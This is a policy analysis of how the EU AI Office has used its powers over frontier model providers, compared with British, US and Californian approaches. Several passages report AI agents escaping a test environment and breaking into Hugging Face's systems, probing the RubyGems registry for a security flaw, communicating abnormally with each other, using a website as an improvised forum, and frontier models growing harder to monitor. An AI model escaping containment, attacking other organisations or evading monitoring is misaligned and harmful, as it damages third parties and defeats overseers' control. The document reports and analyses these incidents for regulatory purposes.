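The people who negotiated the deal have said little about this. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduces statements by Parliament's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Kokalari welcomed workable rules and the pause for high-risk systems, and McNamara welcomed the new ban, but neither mentioned the duties of model providers. Virkkunen spoke of easier innovation "without lowering the bar on safety" in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), but she didn't explain the choice either.

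The closest thing to an official reason is in the Commission's proposal, where it noted that the obligations for general-purpose models already applied. The Commission argued for delaying rules that had not yet taken effect and that nobody was ready to apply. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were late and on authorities that some of the 27 member countries had not yet set up. The rules for general-purpose models depended on a code of practice and one supervisor, and both were in place by November 2025. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards.

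If this explanation is right, the code's existence was enough to protect the rules for models. If the drafters had missed August 2025 as well, model providers would have had the same good argument for delay as the makers of high-risk systems.

This explanation is incomplete, because the Commission's powers over providers had not started either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the first high-risk rules, and legislators could have postponed them by adding one line to the same law. Legislators had the votes and a deadline that discouraged long debate, and the US government would have welcomed the delay.

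The most likely reason European governments didn't seek relief for model developers is that no strong European lobby made it a priority. By 2026 the German campaign was about machines and other industrial products. Manufacturers that build on someone else's model even benefit from the rules for models, which require the developer to document what it supplies. Most of the companies under the heaviest duties are American, and nearly all the large ones had signed the code. European governments therefore had less reason to put political effort into relief for them, and some may have been reluctant to appear to be obeying Trump.

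The EU relaxed the rules that European companies fought hardest but kept the ones that the American government had attacked most directly. American pressure could still affect how willing the Commission is to use its powers, even if the law stays the same.

### Could legislators reopen the rules for models?

The Commission does not appear to have proposed any change to the duties or powers for general-purpose models since the Digital Omnibus, but changes could still come. It is running a Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together, and EDRi expects companies to use the review to attack more of those laws. EDRi worries more that the omnibus has turned implementation into a "de facto second legislative arena", where a company that lost the argument over a law can try again before the law applies.

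That worry seems justified for rules that haven't started yet. It applies less to the rules for models, because they are already in force and model providers have paid for much of the compliance work.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Supporters of stronger supervision could use this review to ask for inspections and daily penalties in cases about models, and opponents could use it to ask for cuts.

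A second proposal from November 2025, the Data Omnibus, is still before Parliament and the Council. Caroli expects it to matter more than the changes to the AI Act, because it would loosen privacy law, partly to make it easier to train models on personal data. It would help frontier model developers but wouldn't change their obligations to the AI Office.

Demand for further cuts continues. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found in July that industry thought the deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only postponed the problem, with changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will ask for another delay as December 2027 approaches, and the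 bill granting it could also amend the rules on models.

Changing the mandate would require agreement from both Parliament and the Council, which is much harder to get than a minister's decision in London or Washington. But the process is not especially slow when a majority wants the change. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the Digital Omnibus took eight months.

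## What has the AI Office done with its powers so far?

By 6 December 2026 the AI Office had used one of its formal powers, the power to demand information. The Commission has not announced a model evaluation, a formal proceeding, a binding commitment, an order or a fine. Bloomberg reported that the Commission may open its first proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

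| Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | First round on 24 August, more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluating a model | None |
| Formal proceedings | None, though the press reports that the Commission is preparing two |
| Binding commitments | None |
| Requiring changes, restriction or withdrawal | None |
| Fines | None |

The Office could be testing a model without having announced it. An order or a fine is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because the company would probably contest it.

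### The year without sanctions

From August 2025 to August 2026, when the Commission could not yet enforce providers' duties, the Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission says that providers sent it information and that officials used the talks to improve how the companies assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, found the supervision "very cooperative".

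The Commission doesn't appear to have published what any company changed as a result. Outsiders can check compliance with one duty, because every provider has to publish a summary of its model's training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none at all, and that some had ignored the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

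Part of this may be lawful, since models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies also have a particular reason to say little about training data, because copyright owners could use the summary to sue them. The talks about safety may have gone better, but the results the public can see from a year of dialogue are not impressive.

Like Britain, the EU depended on consent for access to models during that year. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to supervise such models. By June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The UK institute had already published its own test results. Virkkunen replied to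 Müller that requests for information and access would become binding in August.

### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Some accounts give 29 August instead, but that seems to be the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. Euractiv had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, so 24 August is almost certainly right.

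More than 30 companies received questions, but most of them probably had to answer only about copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Those questions covered three subjects:

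- Security, meaning how a developer protects its models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model. In October Virkkunen added that the Office was asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- Outside evaluation, including how much access evaluators get and what the developer does with their recommendations.
- Monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

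These are sensible places to start, because the code of practice gives companies a lot of discretion on all three. None of the public descriptions mentions the risk tiers that companies set for themselves and use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen first refused to name any, then told journalists in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said several Chinese companies, which she didn't name, had also received binding requests. The best-known Chinese developers have not signed the code, so the Office had no voluntary commitments to hold them to.

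Some developers of advanced models received no request in August. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate early, but the Commission may have less in writing about the companies it talks to most, and informal answers are harder to use in a later case.

Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The company has to reply only if the Commission issues a formal decision. The AI Act's article on fines doesn't make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar process in practice, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company stays silent, and the company risks a fine only after that. The Office therefore seems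 to have begun with its mildest formal power, the request for information, and to have used the milder form of it.

### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office went further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Euronews story also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

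The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc dates the questions about the incidents to October, while Uuk wrote in late November that the Commission had asked for additional information, so the Commission may have sent one or two rounds of follow-up questions.

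The question about monitoring matters most for future models. The Office already knew of the problem with GPT-6 Astra, and it can now find out whether other developers see the same trend.

Both companies have replied. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and entered part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began.

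The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" had already applied for almost a year, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office when the Commission could not have fined it for staying silent, which is some evidence that a legal duty influences companies even before anyone can enforce it.

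Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He may be right about the order of events, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's notification arrived before or after its public post. But his call to use the powers was premature, because in July the Office didn't yet have any to use against OpenAI.

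He had a better point about the Office's dependence on companies for information, and events in September supported it. Independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

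Euractiv inferred that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's wording makes easy. The Act's definition covers harm that has actually happened, so an agent that probes a software registry and does no lasting damage may fall outside it. The definition also refers to AI systems and not to models, which gives providers another argument for a narrow reading.

Legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel that advises the Office.

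The gap is serious because near misses are often the best warning a regulator gets. EU aviation law requires pilots and airlines to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. A similar rule for AI would have covered RubyGems. Until the law changes, the Office can only press companies to report more than they must. In early September it warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, and two weeks later OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting.

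### Can the Commission punish a test that went wrong?

If the Commission opens proceedings over the summer's incidents, the companies will probably rely first on the Act's exemption for research and testing. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption covered both incidents, and the analysis on Huxiu makes a similar argument. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

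The facts may help the Commission in OpenAI's case. Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. GPT-6 Sol was released only in September, so the Commission's argument depends largely on which version was used in the test. The exemption for models that have not reached the market would not apply if it was an earlier version already on sale in Europe. If it was the unreleased version, the Commission could still argue that OpenAI had to cover risks from the model's development once it put it on sale.

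Timing is another difficulty. The Commission had no power to fine providers in July, so a company could object that a fine for what happened then would be retroactive. That objection is not decisive, because OpenAI's duties already existed. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate isolation of test environments or an incident that the company still had not reported.

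The Commission could punish a misleading answer to one of the autumn's requests even more easily, because it would not have to prove that the test itself broke the law. There is no public sign that either company has misled the Commission.

Losing a case over the research exemption would damage the AI Office more than losing a case over a fine, because the court would have confirmed that the Office cannot supervise models during some of the most dangerous periods, when developers run them with few safeguards and don't yet know what they can do. Winning would settle much of the dispute over models that companies use only internally. Legislators would learn from either ruling whether they need to amend the Act.

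So far the press has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as possible targets. Huxiu's account of the summer also includes Meta's model Muse Spark, and Meta has not signed the code. If Meta's incident was comparable, the Commission will have to explain why it treated Meta differently.

### Does the Office have enough people?

Stan's figure of 36 staff covers only the AI Office unit that evaluates models. In June, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and over 40 probably describe the same team, counted differently. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is relevant to the incidents of 2026 but less useful for judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

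| Team | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI Office as a whole, June 2026 | More than 140 |
| Its AI safety unit, June 2026 | More than 40 |
| Its evaluation unit, July 2026 | 36 |
| Size of the safety unit that the code's drafters asked for | 100 |
| UK institute, technical specialists only | More than 100 |

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement of the Act, estimates that 160 staff will be needed by 2030. This probably counts only the people who supervise advanced models, since the Office as a whole already has nearly that many staff. If so, the present team would have to quadruple in about four years.

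If ten providers each release four models a year, the Office will receive 40 Model Reports, or about one for every member of its safety unit. The unit could read them all, but it could not also repeat the tests behind most of them while handling incidents, requests for information and perhaps two formal cases against companies with large legal teams.

In August the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. His field is verification, which means checking mathematically that a system behaves as intended. The Commission says he will support model testing as well as innovation and the adoption of AI, so he will have to divide his time between the Office's two missions.

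Abate also sits on the scientific panel, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the code's safety chapter. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. It has not publicly issued a qualified alert. An alert about incidents the Office was already investigating would have achieved little, but one about the trend in monitoring might have been more useful.

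The outside contracts that the Commission advertised in 2025 should also help with evaluations. The Commission does not appear to have announced that contractors have tested any provider's model under its new powers. Contractors can build tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but officials still have to decide what the results mean for a company's legal duties.

The Office also takes reports from outsiders. It has one channel for downstream providers, another for whistleblowers, and a complaint tool that anyone can use to report the provider of an AI system it supervises, such as ChatGPT. There are no public figures on how many reports any of the three has received.

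The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of the three. According to Huxiu, security experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications between its models during tests in May and let the training continue. Employees knew of this months before any regulator did. But the tool is useful only if employees know it exists and trust the Commission to protect them.

### How the pace compares with the Digital Services Act

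The Digital Services Act is the best guide to how fast the Commission might act, because the same directorate enforces it, with similar powers over some similar companies. The first fine under that Act was against X, Elon Musk's social network.

| Step | Digital Services Act, case against X | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement could begin | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023 (day 48) | 24 August 2026 (day 22) |
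| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 (day 115) | None by 6 December 2026 (day 126) |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 (day 322) | None |
| First fine | 5 December 2025 (day 833) | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time. That comparison is a little generous, because the Office had already spent a year talking to the providers. It is now slightly behind on formal proceedings, but would be about level if the Commission opened a case in December. If that case moved at the same pace as the one against X, the first fine under the AI Act would come in November 2028.

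Large developers release several models a year, so a fine in late 2028 would probably concern models that nobody uses any more. It could still deter a company from repeating the same practices, but it would not reduce the risk from the original model.

The Commission has sometimes been much faster. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. Withdrawing one product feature is easier than changing how a company tests every new model. Still, the case is a better precedent for the AI Office than the one against X, because supervising frontier models is meant to change what companies do before the next release.

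### Should the Office have started with dialogue?

The Commission argues for dialogue partly on practical grounds. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and many questions, such as how to tell whether a test environment is secure, have no agreed answer yet. Talking to a developer's engineers can also be much faster than a legal dispute. The Office's safety unit has about 40 people, too few to take on every provider at once.

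There is also a legal reason. The Office normally has to ask for documents before it evaluates a model. If it had skipped this step in August, the first provider it tested could easily have challenged the evaluation in court, unless the Office had justified it as an investigation of systemic risk.

Critics answer that companies will stop taking the powers seriously if they never see them used. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by early October the Commission faced complaints in Brussels about the pace and resourcing of enforcement, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The following month, three AI policy organisations, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests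 with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

OpenAI's reporting record gives the critics some support. The company reported the incident that was already becoming public but not two smaller ones, and as far as is known it has not been penalized for that. But four months is too short a time to call the powers unused. If the Commission had fined OpenAI in November, before reading the replies, it would probably have lost on appeal, and that would have weakened the powers more than waiting.

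The letter's second demand seems more urgent than its first. Its signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about such things as computing power and test results. The requests for information have not checked these claims, because they only produced more statements from the same companies. The Office could check them through an evaluation, by choosing one recent model, repeating a few of the provider's most important tests, and comparing the results with the provider's report. It would only need to show that the documents were insufficient, even if it did not suspect a breach.

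Virkkunen has taken a tougher line in public than the Office has in its requests. Asked about industry warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, she told journalists that the warnings might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission can itself keep such a model off the EU market, but it has not yet said what evidence would persuade it to do so.

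## Did the EU's legal footing make its frontier-risk work more durable?

The AI Act probably protected the EU's mandate to supervise frontier models, but it has not yet made the work itself more durable than Britain's, which has no law behind it. There is good evidence that a law is harder to undo than a minister's decision, but mixed evidence that this is why the EU's rules for models survived 2025 and 2026. It is too early to say how much testing of models those rules will lead officials to do.

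### What it takes to undo each mandate

| Change | Who has to agree | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the order behind the US center | The president | Trump did it on his first day in office |
| Change the US center's name and remit | The Commerce Secretary | Lutnick did it by announcement |
| Change the UK institute's name and remit | The minister responsible | Kyle did it by announcement |
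| Move or close the UK institute | The Prime Minister | Burnham moved it without a vote |
| Amend the AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and the Council | The Digital Omnibus took 250 days and left the rules for models almost unchanged |
| Leave the AI Office's powers unused | The Commission | The Office has used one of them |

Only the Commission can propose a change to the AI Act. Parliament then has to approve it by a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 governments have to agree, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a change if they represent more than 35% of the population. Germany and France have about a third between them, so they would need two partners to block one. The Council normally has to be unanimous to alter a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

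The rules for models become more vulnerable when the Commission proposes changing another part of the Act, because Parliament and the Council can then add their own amendments. In 2026 they added a ban on sexual deepfakes this way, and they could have weakened the AI Office by the same process.

Still, if politicians do nothing, the Act stays in force. The two institutes need a government that keeps wanting them.

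Some of the EU's frontier-risk work has much weaker protection than the Act itself. The Commission can decide alone not to open a case, and it can move the AI Office's staff to other tasks or accept a narrower code of practice. It can also raise the compute threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Do agencies with a statute live longer?

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested whether American agencies that Congress creates by statute outlive those that the executive sets up. He took 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 from the government's manual and followed each until it closed or the data ended. For each year he recorded factors such as which party held the White House, whether the country was at war, and whether the agency had its own budget line. He then estimated how each factor changed the agency's hazard rate, the chance that it would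 close in a given year if it had survived until then.

By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies, or 59%, had closed, although the article gives the figure as 62%. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as the others. The risk of closure rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was founded. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress.

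The model multiplies these effects, so one can work out roughly what a statute would have done for the US center in 2025. Take the risk for an agency with no statute, a friendly president and a divided government as 1. With an unfriendly president whose party also controls Congress, which was the center's position in 2025, the risk becomes

1.68 × 1.95 = 3.3.

A statute would have reduced that to

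0.48 × 3.3 = 1.6.

(Each multiplier is *e* raised to the power of Lewis's coefficient: 0.52 for the unfriendly president, 0.67 for unified government and −0.73 for the statute.) So a statute would have halved the center's risk but still left it higher than when Biden's administration founded the center. The figures are only illustrative, because Lewis left out research institutions and very small offices, and the center is arguably both.

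According to Lewis, statutes help because ending a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and because such an agency can build support on the committees that oversee and fund it. But Congress may also tend to write into law the agencies it already likes, which would probably last longer anyway. Lewis's model doesn't directly measure an agency's popularity, so a statute could reduce the risk of closure by less than half. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found no difference between statutory agencies and others, but his sample missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

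Lewis does not count an agency as closed if it is only renamed or moved intact into a larger one. By that standard, the US center has not closed. Lewis also notes that when American politicians abolish an agency, another one usually takes over its functions. Roughly the opposite happened to the center, which still exists but has lost its lead role on cyber benchmarks to the NSA.

In a footnote, Lewis suggests that detailed statutes, procedures or budget rules may protect a policy better than an agency's structure does. The AI Act comes close to this approach, although it does not fix a budget. It sets out at length what providers must do and what the Commission may demand from them, but it hardly creates an organisation.

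### How the three bodies compare

The scores below are judgements about the position in December 2026.

| Measure | AI Office | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Strong: the Act gives the Commission the task | Weak: the government can close it | Weak: the administration can close it |
| Scope | Fair: providers' duties are unchanged, but the code's compulsory risks fell from six to four in drafting | Fair: it dropped bias but works on all four of those risks | Weak: its task list clearly covers two of the four |
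| Capacity | Fair: a safety unit of about 40 and a legal right of access | Strong: more than 100 specialists, though access to new models lapsed in September 2026 | Weak: about 30 staff and no permanent director |
| Use | Fair: requests for information, no known evaluation | Strong: it tests models before release and publishes results | Fair: it has tested models all along but has stopped publishing |

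Legal footing alone does not explain how durable this work is. Neither the UK institute nor the US center has a statute or any power to compel companies, yet the UK institute kept its funding and took on more work, while the US center lost its directors and its freedom to publish. The obvious difference is that British ministers of both parties have wanted the institute and paid for it.

Frontier-risk work can last without a law as long as the government supports it. It is not yet clear what would happen in Britain if that support ended. The closest thing to a test came when the White House interrupted Britain's access to new models.

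### One law, different results

Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which is the clearest evidence against crediting the law for the durability of the EU's frontier-risk work. Those rules are in the same regulation as the rules for models, and the same three institutions had to agree to change them. Putting a rule in law isn't enough to prevent its delay when influential industries want one and nobody is ready to apply the rule.

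However, the EU had to pass a law to delay its high-risk rules, which took a published proposal, eight months of negotiation and recorded votes. The delay has fixed end dates, which only another law can change. By contrast, officials simply told the US center to pause its public reports. Congress did not vote on the pause, and nobody has announced when regular publication will resume.

In its other concessions, the EU gave up most where the fewest people had to agree, though the pressure was the same. The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which it could do alone. The code's list of compulsory risks, which no legislature had to approve, got shorter. Parliament and the Council delayed the high-risk rules without repealing them, and left model providers' duties unchanged.

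This is probably the best evidence that the legal footing mattered, because it compares decisions by many of the same politicians in the same eighteen months. It is well short of proof, because negotiations on the directive were already stuck and the code's drafters had a legal argument for a shorter list. The rules for models also had a finished code, while the high-risk rules still lacked their standards.

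### Could something else explain it?

The EU had no change of government like the American one. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and she is still the Commission's president, so in Lewis's terms the Act has always had a friendly president. Britain changed its governing party in 2024 and its prime minister in 2026, and its institute survived both changes. A new government therefore seems to threaten the work it inherits only if it opposes that work, and the AI Act has not faced a Commission that opposes it.

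A hostile party would find it harder to take power in Brussels than in Washington, because it would need the Commission, a majority in Parliament and enough of the 27 national governments, which voters choose at different times. But some of that protection comes from how the EU works and has little to do with the AI Act, since Trump couldn't have revoked the AI Office even if it rested only on the Commission's decision of January 2024.

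Another explanation is that few frontier developers are European, so European governments had little reason to seek relief for them. This explains which rules changed at least as well as the EU's legal footing does. It can't be the full explanation, because California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has passed its own law on frontier models.

The calm of 2025 is weak evidence of durability, because the Commission couldn't use its powers over models until August 2026. Until then, companies had less reason to attack the powers, and the US government had no fines to retaliate against. But rules are easiest to postpone before they take effect, as happened with the high-risk rules, and the powers over models were not postponed. They have not yet been tested by an order or a large fine against an American company.

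### California's frontier law

A better test would keep the hostile president and change only the legal footing. California comes closest to this. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law requires less of developers than the AI Act does. Companies write most of the disclosures themselves, and no model has to meet a set standard before release.

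In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. According to LawAI, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over them and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) adds that the administration would use conditions on federal funding against them, but that state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them. Trump had ended Biden's order with just a signature, but he couldn't end a state law such as SB 53 that way.

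The Justice Department first challenged a different law. On 24 April 2026 it moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that the law compels discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was also the only state law the order named.

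xAI had separately sued over a California law on disclosing training data. A court refused to suspend that law while the case continues, and xAI's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described it. Moses counts California's laws among the task force's targets, but the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

The choice of Colorado suggests that frontier-risk work may also have lasted partly because governments of every kind worry about weapons and cyberattacks. Colorado's law is about discrimination by AI systems, much like parts of the EU's high-risk rules. Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, and the code's drafters took discrimination off their compulsory list. Work on weapons and cyberattacks continued in all three places, with or without a law.

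Congress could override SB 53, and some members have tried. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office, in a document, describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft would replace them with federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which state attorneys general could enforce. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

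That would be much milder than repeal, since the work would continue under federal law. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it turns today's minimum for state laws into a maximum. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law. It does not appear to have passed.

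By October 2026, New York and Illinois had followed California's SB 53 with their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. A year of federal opposition has not removed SB 53 or stopped other states from copying it.

Trump could narrow the US center's work by instruction, but he has had to go through courts and Congress to get at state laws. This contrast is weaker support for the claim about legal footing than it first appears, because SB 53 may owe its durability as much to California having its own government, which Trump doesn't run, as to being a statute. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory outside verification, auditors inside companies and kill switches. Trump can't revoke that order either,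 even though it is only a governor's instruction.

### Lasting on paper and working in practice

SB 53 also shows that a law can survive and still miss important incidents. It covers some risks from models that companies use internally, but its disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, thinks it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

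In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, but defined these narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. As OpenAI described it, the RubyGems case might still have fallen outside that definition.

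California acted anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

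Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson doesn't mention SB 53. If the incident fell outside that law, Bonta presumably has to rely on broader laws.

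A determined prosecutor with general powers moved faster than the Commission, whose powers were written specifically for this kind of company. He went from investigation to lawsuit in about three months, while the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies in December. However, a lawsuit is easier to start than to win, and the Commission has to hear a company before it can fine it.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends California's SB 53 as a first step. Ziosi argues that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims, which gives legislators better information for later laws. California would still need enough information about serious incidents and people who can evaluate models. The AI Office has the same two problems, despite its stronger powers.

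### The best case for each side

The best argument for the EU's approach is that a law helps most when a government loses interest in testing or gives in to pressure. A government that likes testing will pay for it with or without a law, as Britain's does. In 2026 American officials could restrict the US center's publications by instruction and interrupt the UK institute's access with a request to two companies. They had no such control over the Commission's right to demand information, which the AI Office used within about three weeks of getting it.

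A legal power is also more durable than an institute. The next Commission will still have the right to order evaluations even if this one never does. If a British government closed its institute, however, the specialists would probably go to AI companies, and a later government would have to start again.

Critics of the EU's approach can answer that the public needs somebody to test models now. The UK institute has been doing so for about three years and publishes much of what it finds, while the Commission hasn't announced any evaluations. Christoph warned before the powers took effect that the EU's framework could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. An unused mandate might even do harm if people elsewhere assume that the Commission is testing models.

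A legal footing also makes mistakes harder to correct. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is too narrow to cover many near misses, and it will stay that way until the Commission, Parliament and the Council agree on a better one. The UK institute did not have to ask a legislature before investigating why models attack real targets. California has a milder version of the problem because, as Moses notes, new laws there usually take effect only the following January.

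The supporters are more convincing about the durability of the mandate, but the critics are more convincing about the work done so far. The Act has made it much harder for one politician to end the EU's supervision of frontier models. It has done less to protect staffing levels, because the posts still depend on the EU's yearly budget.
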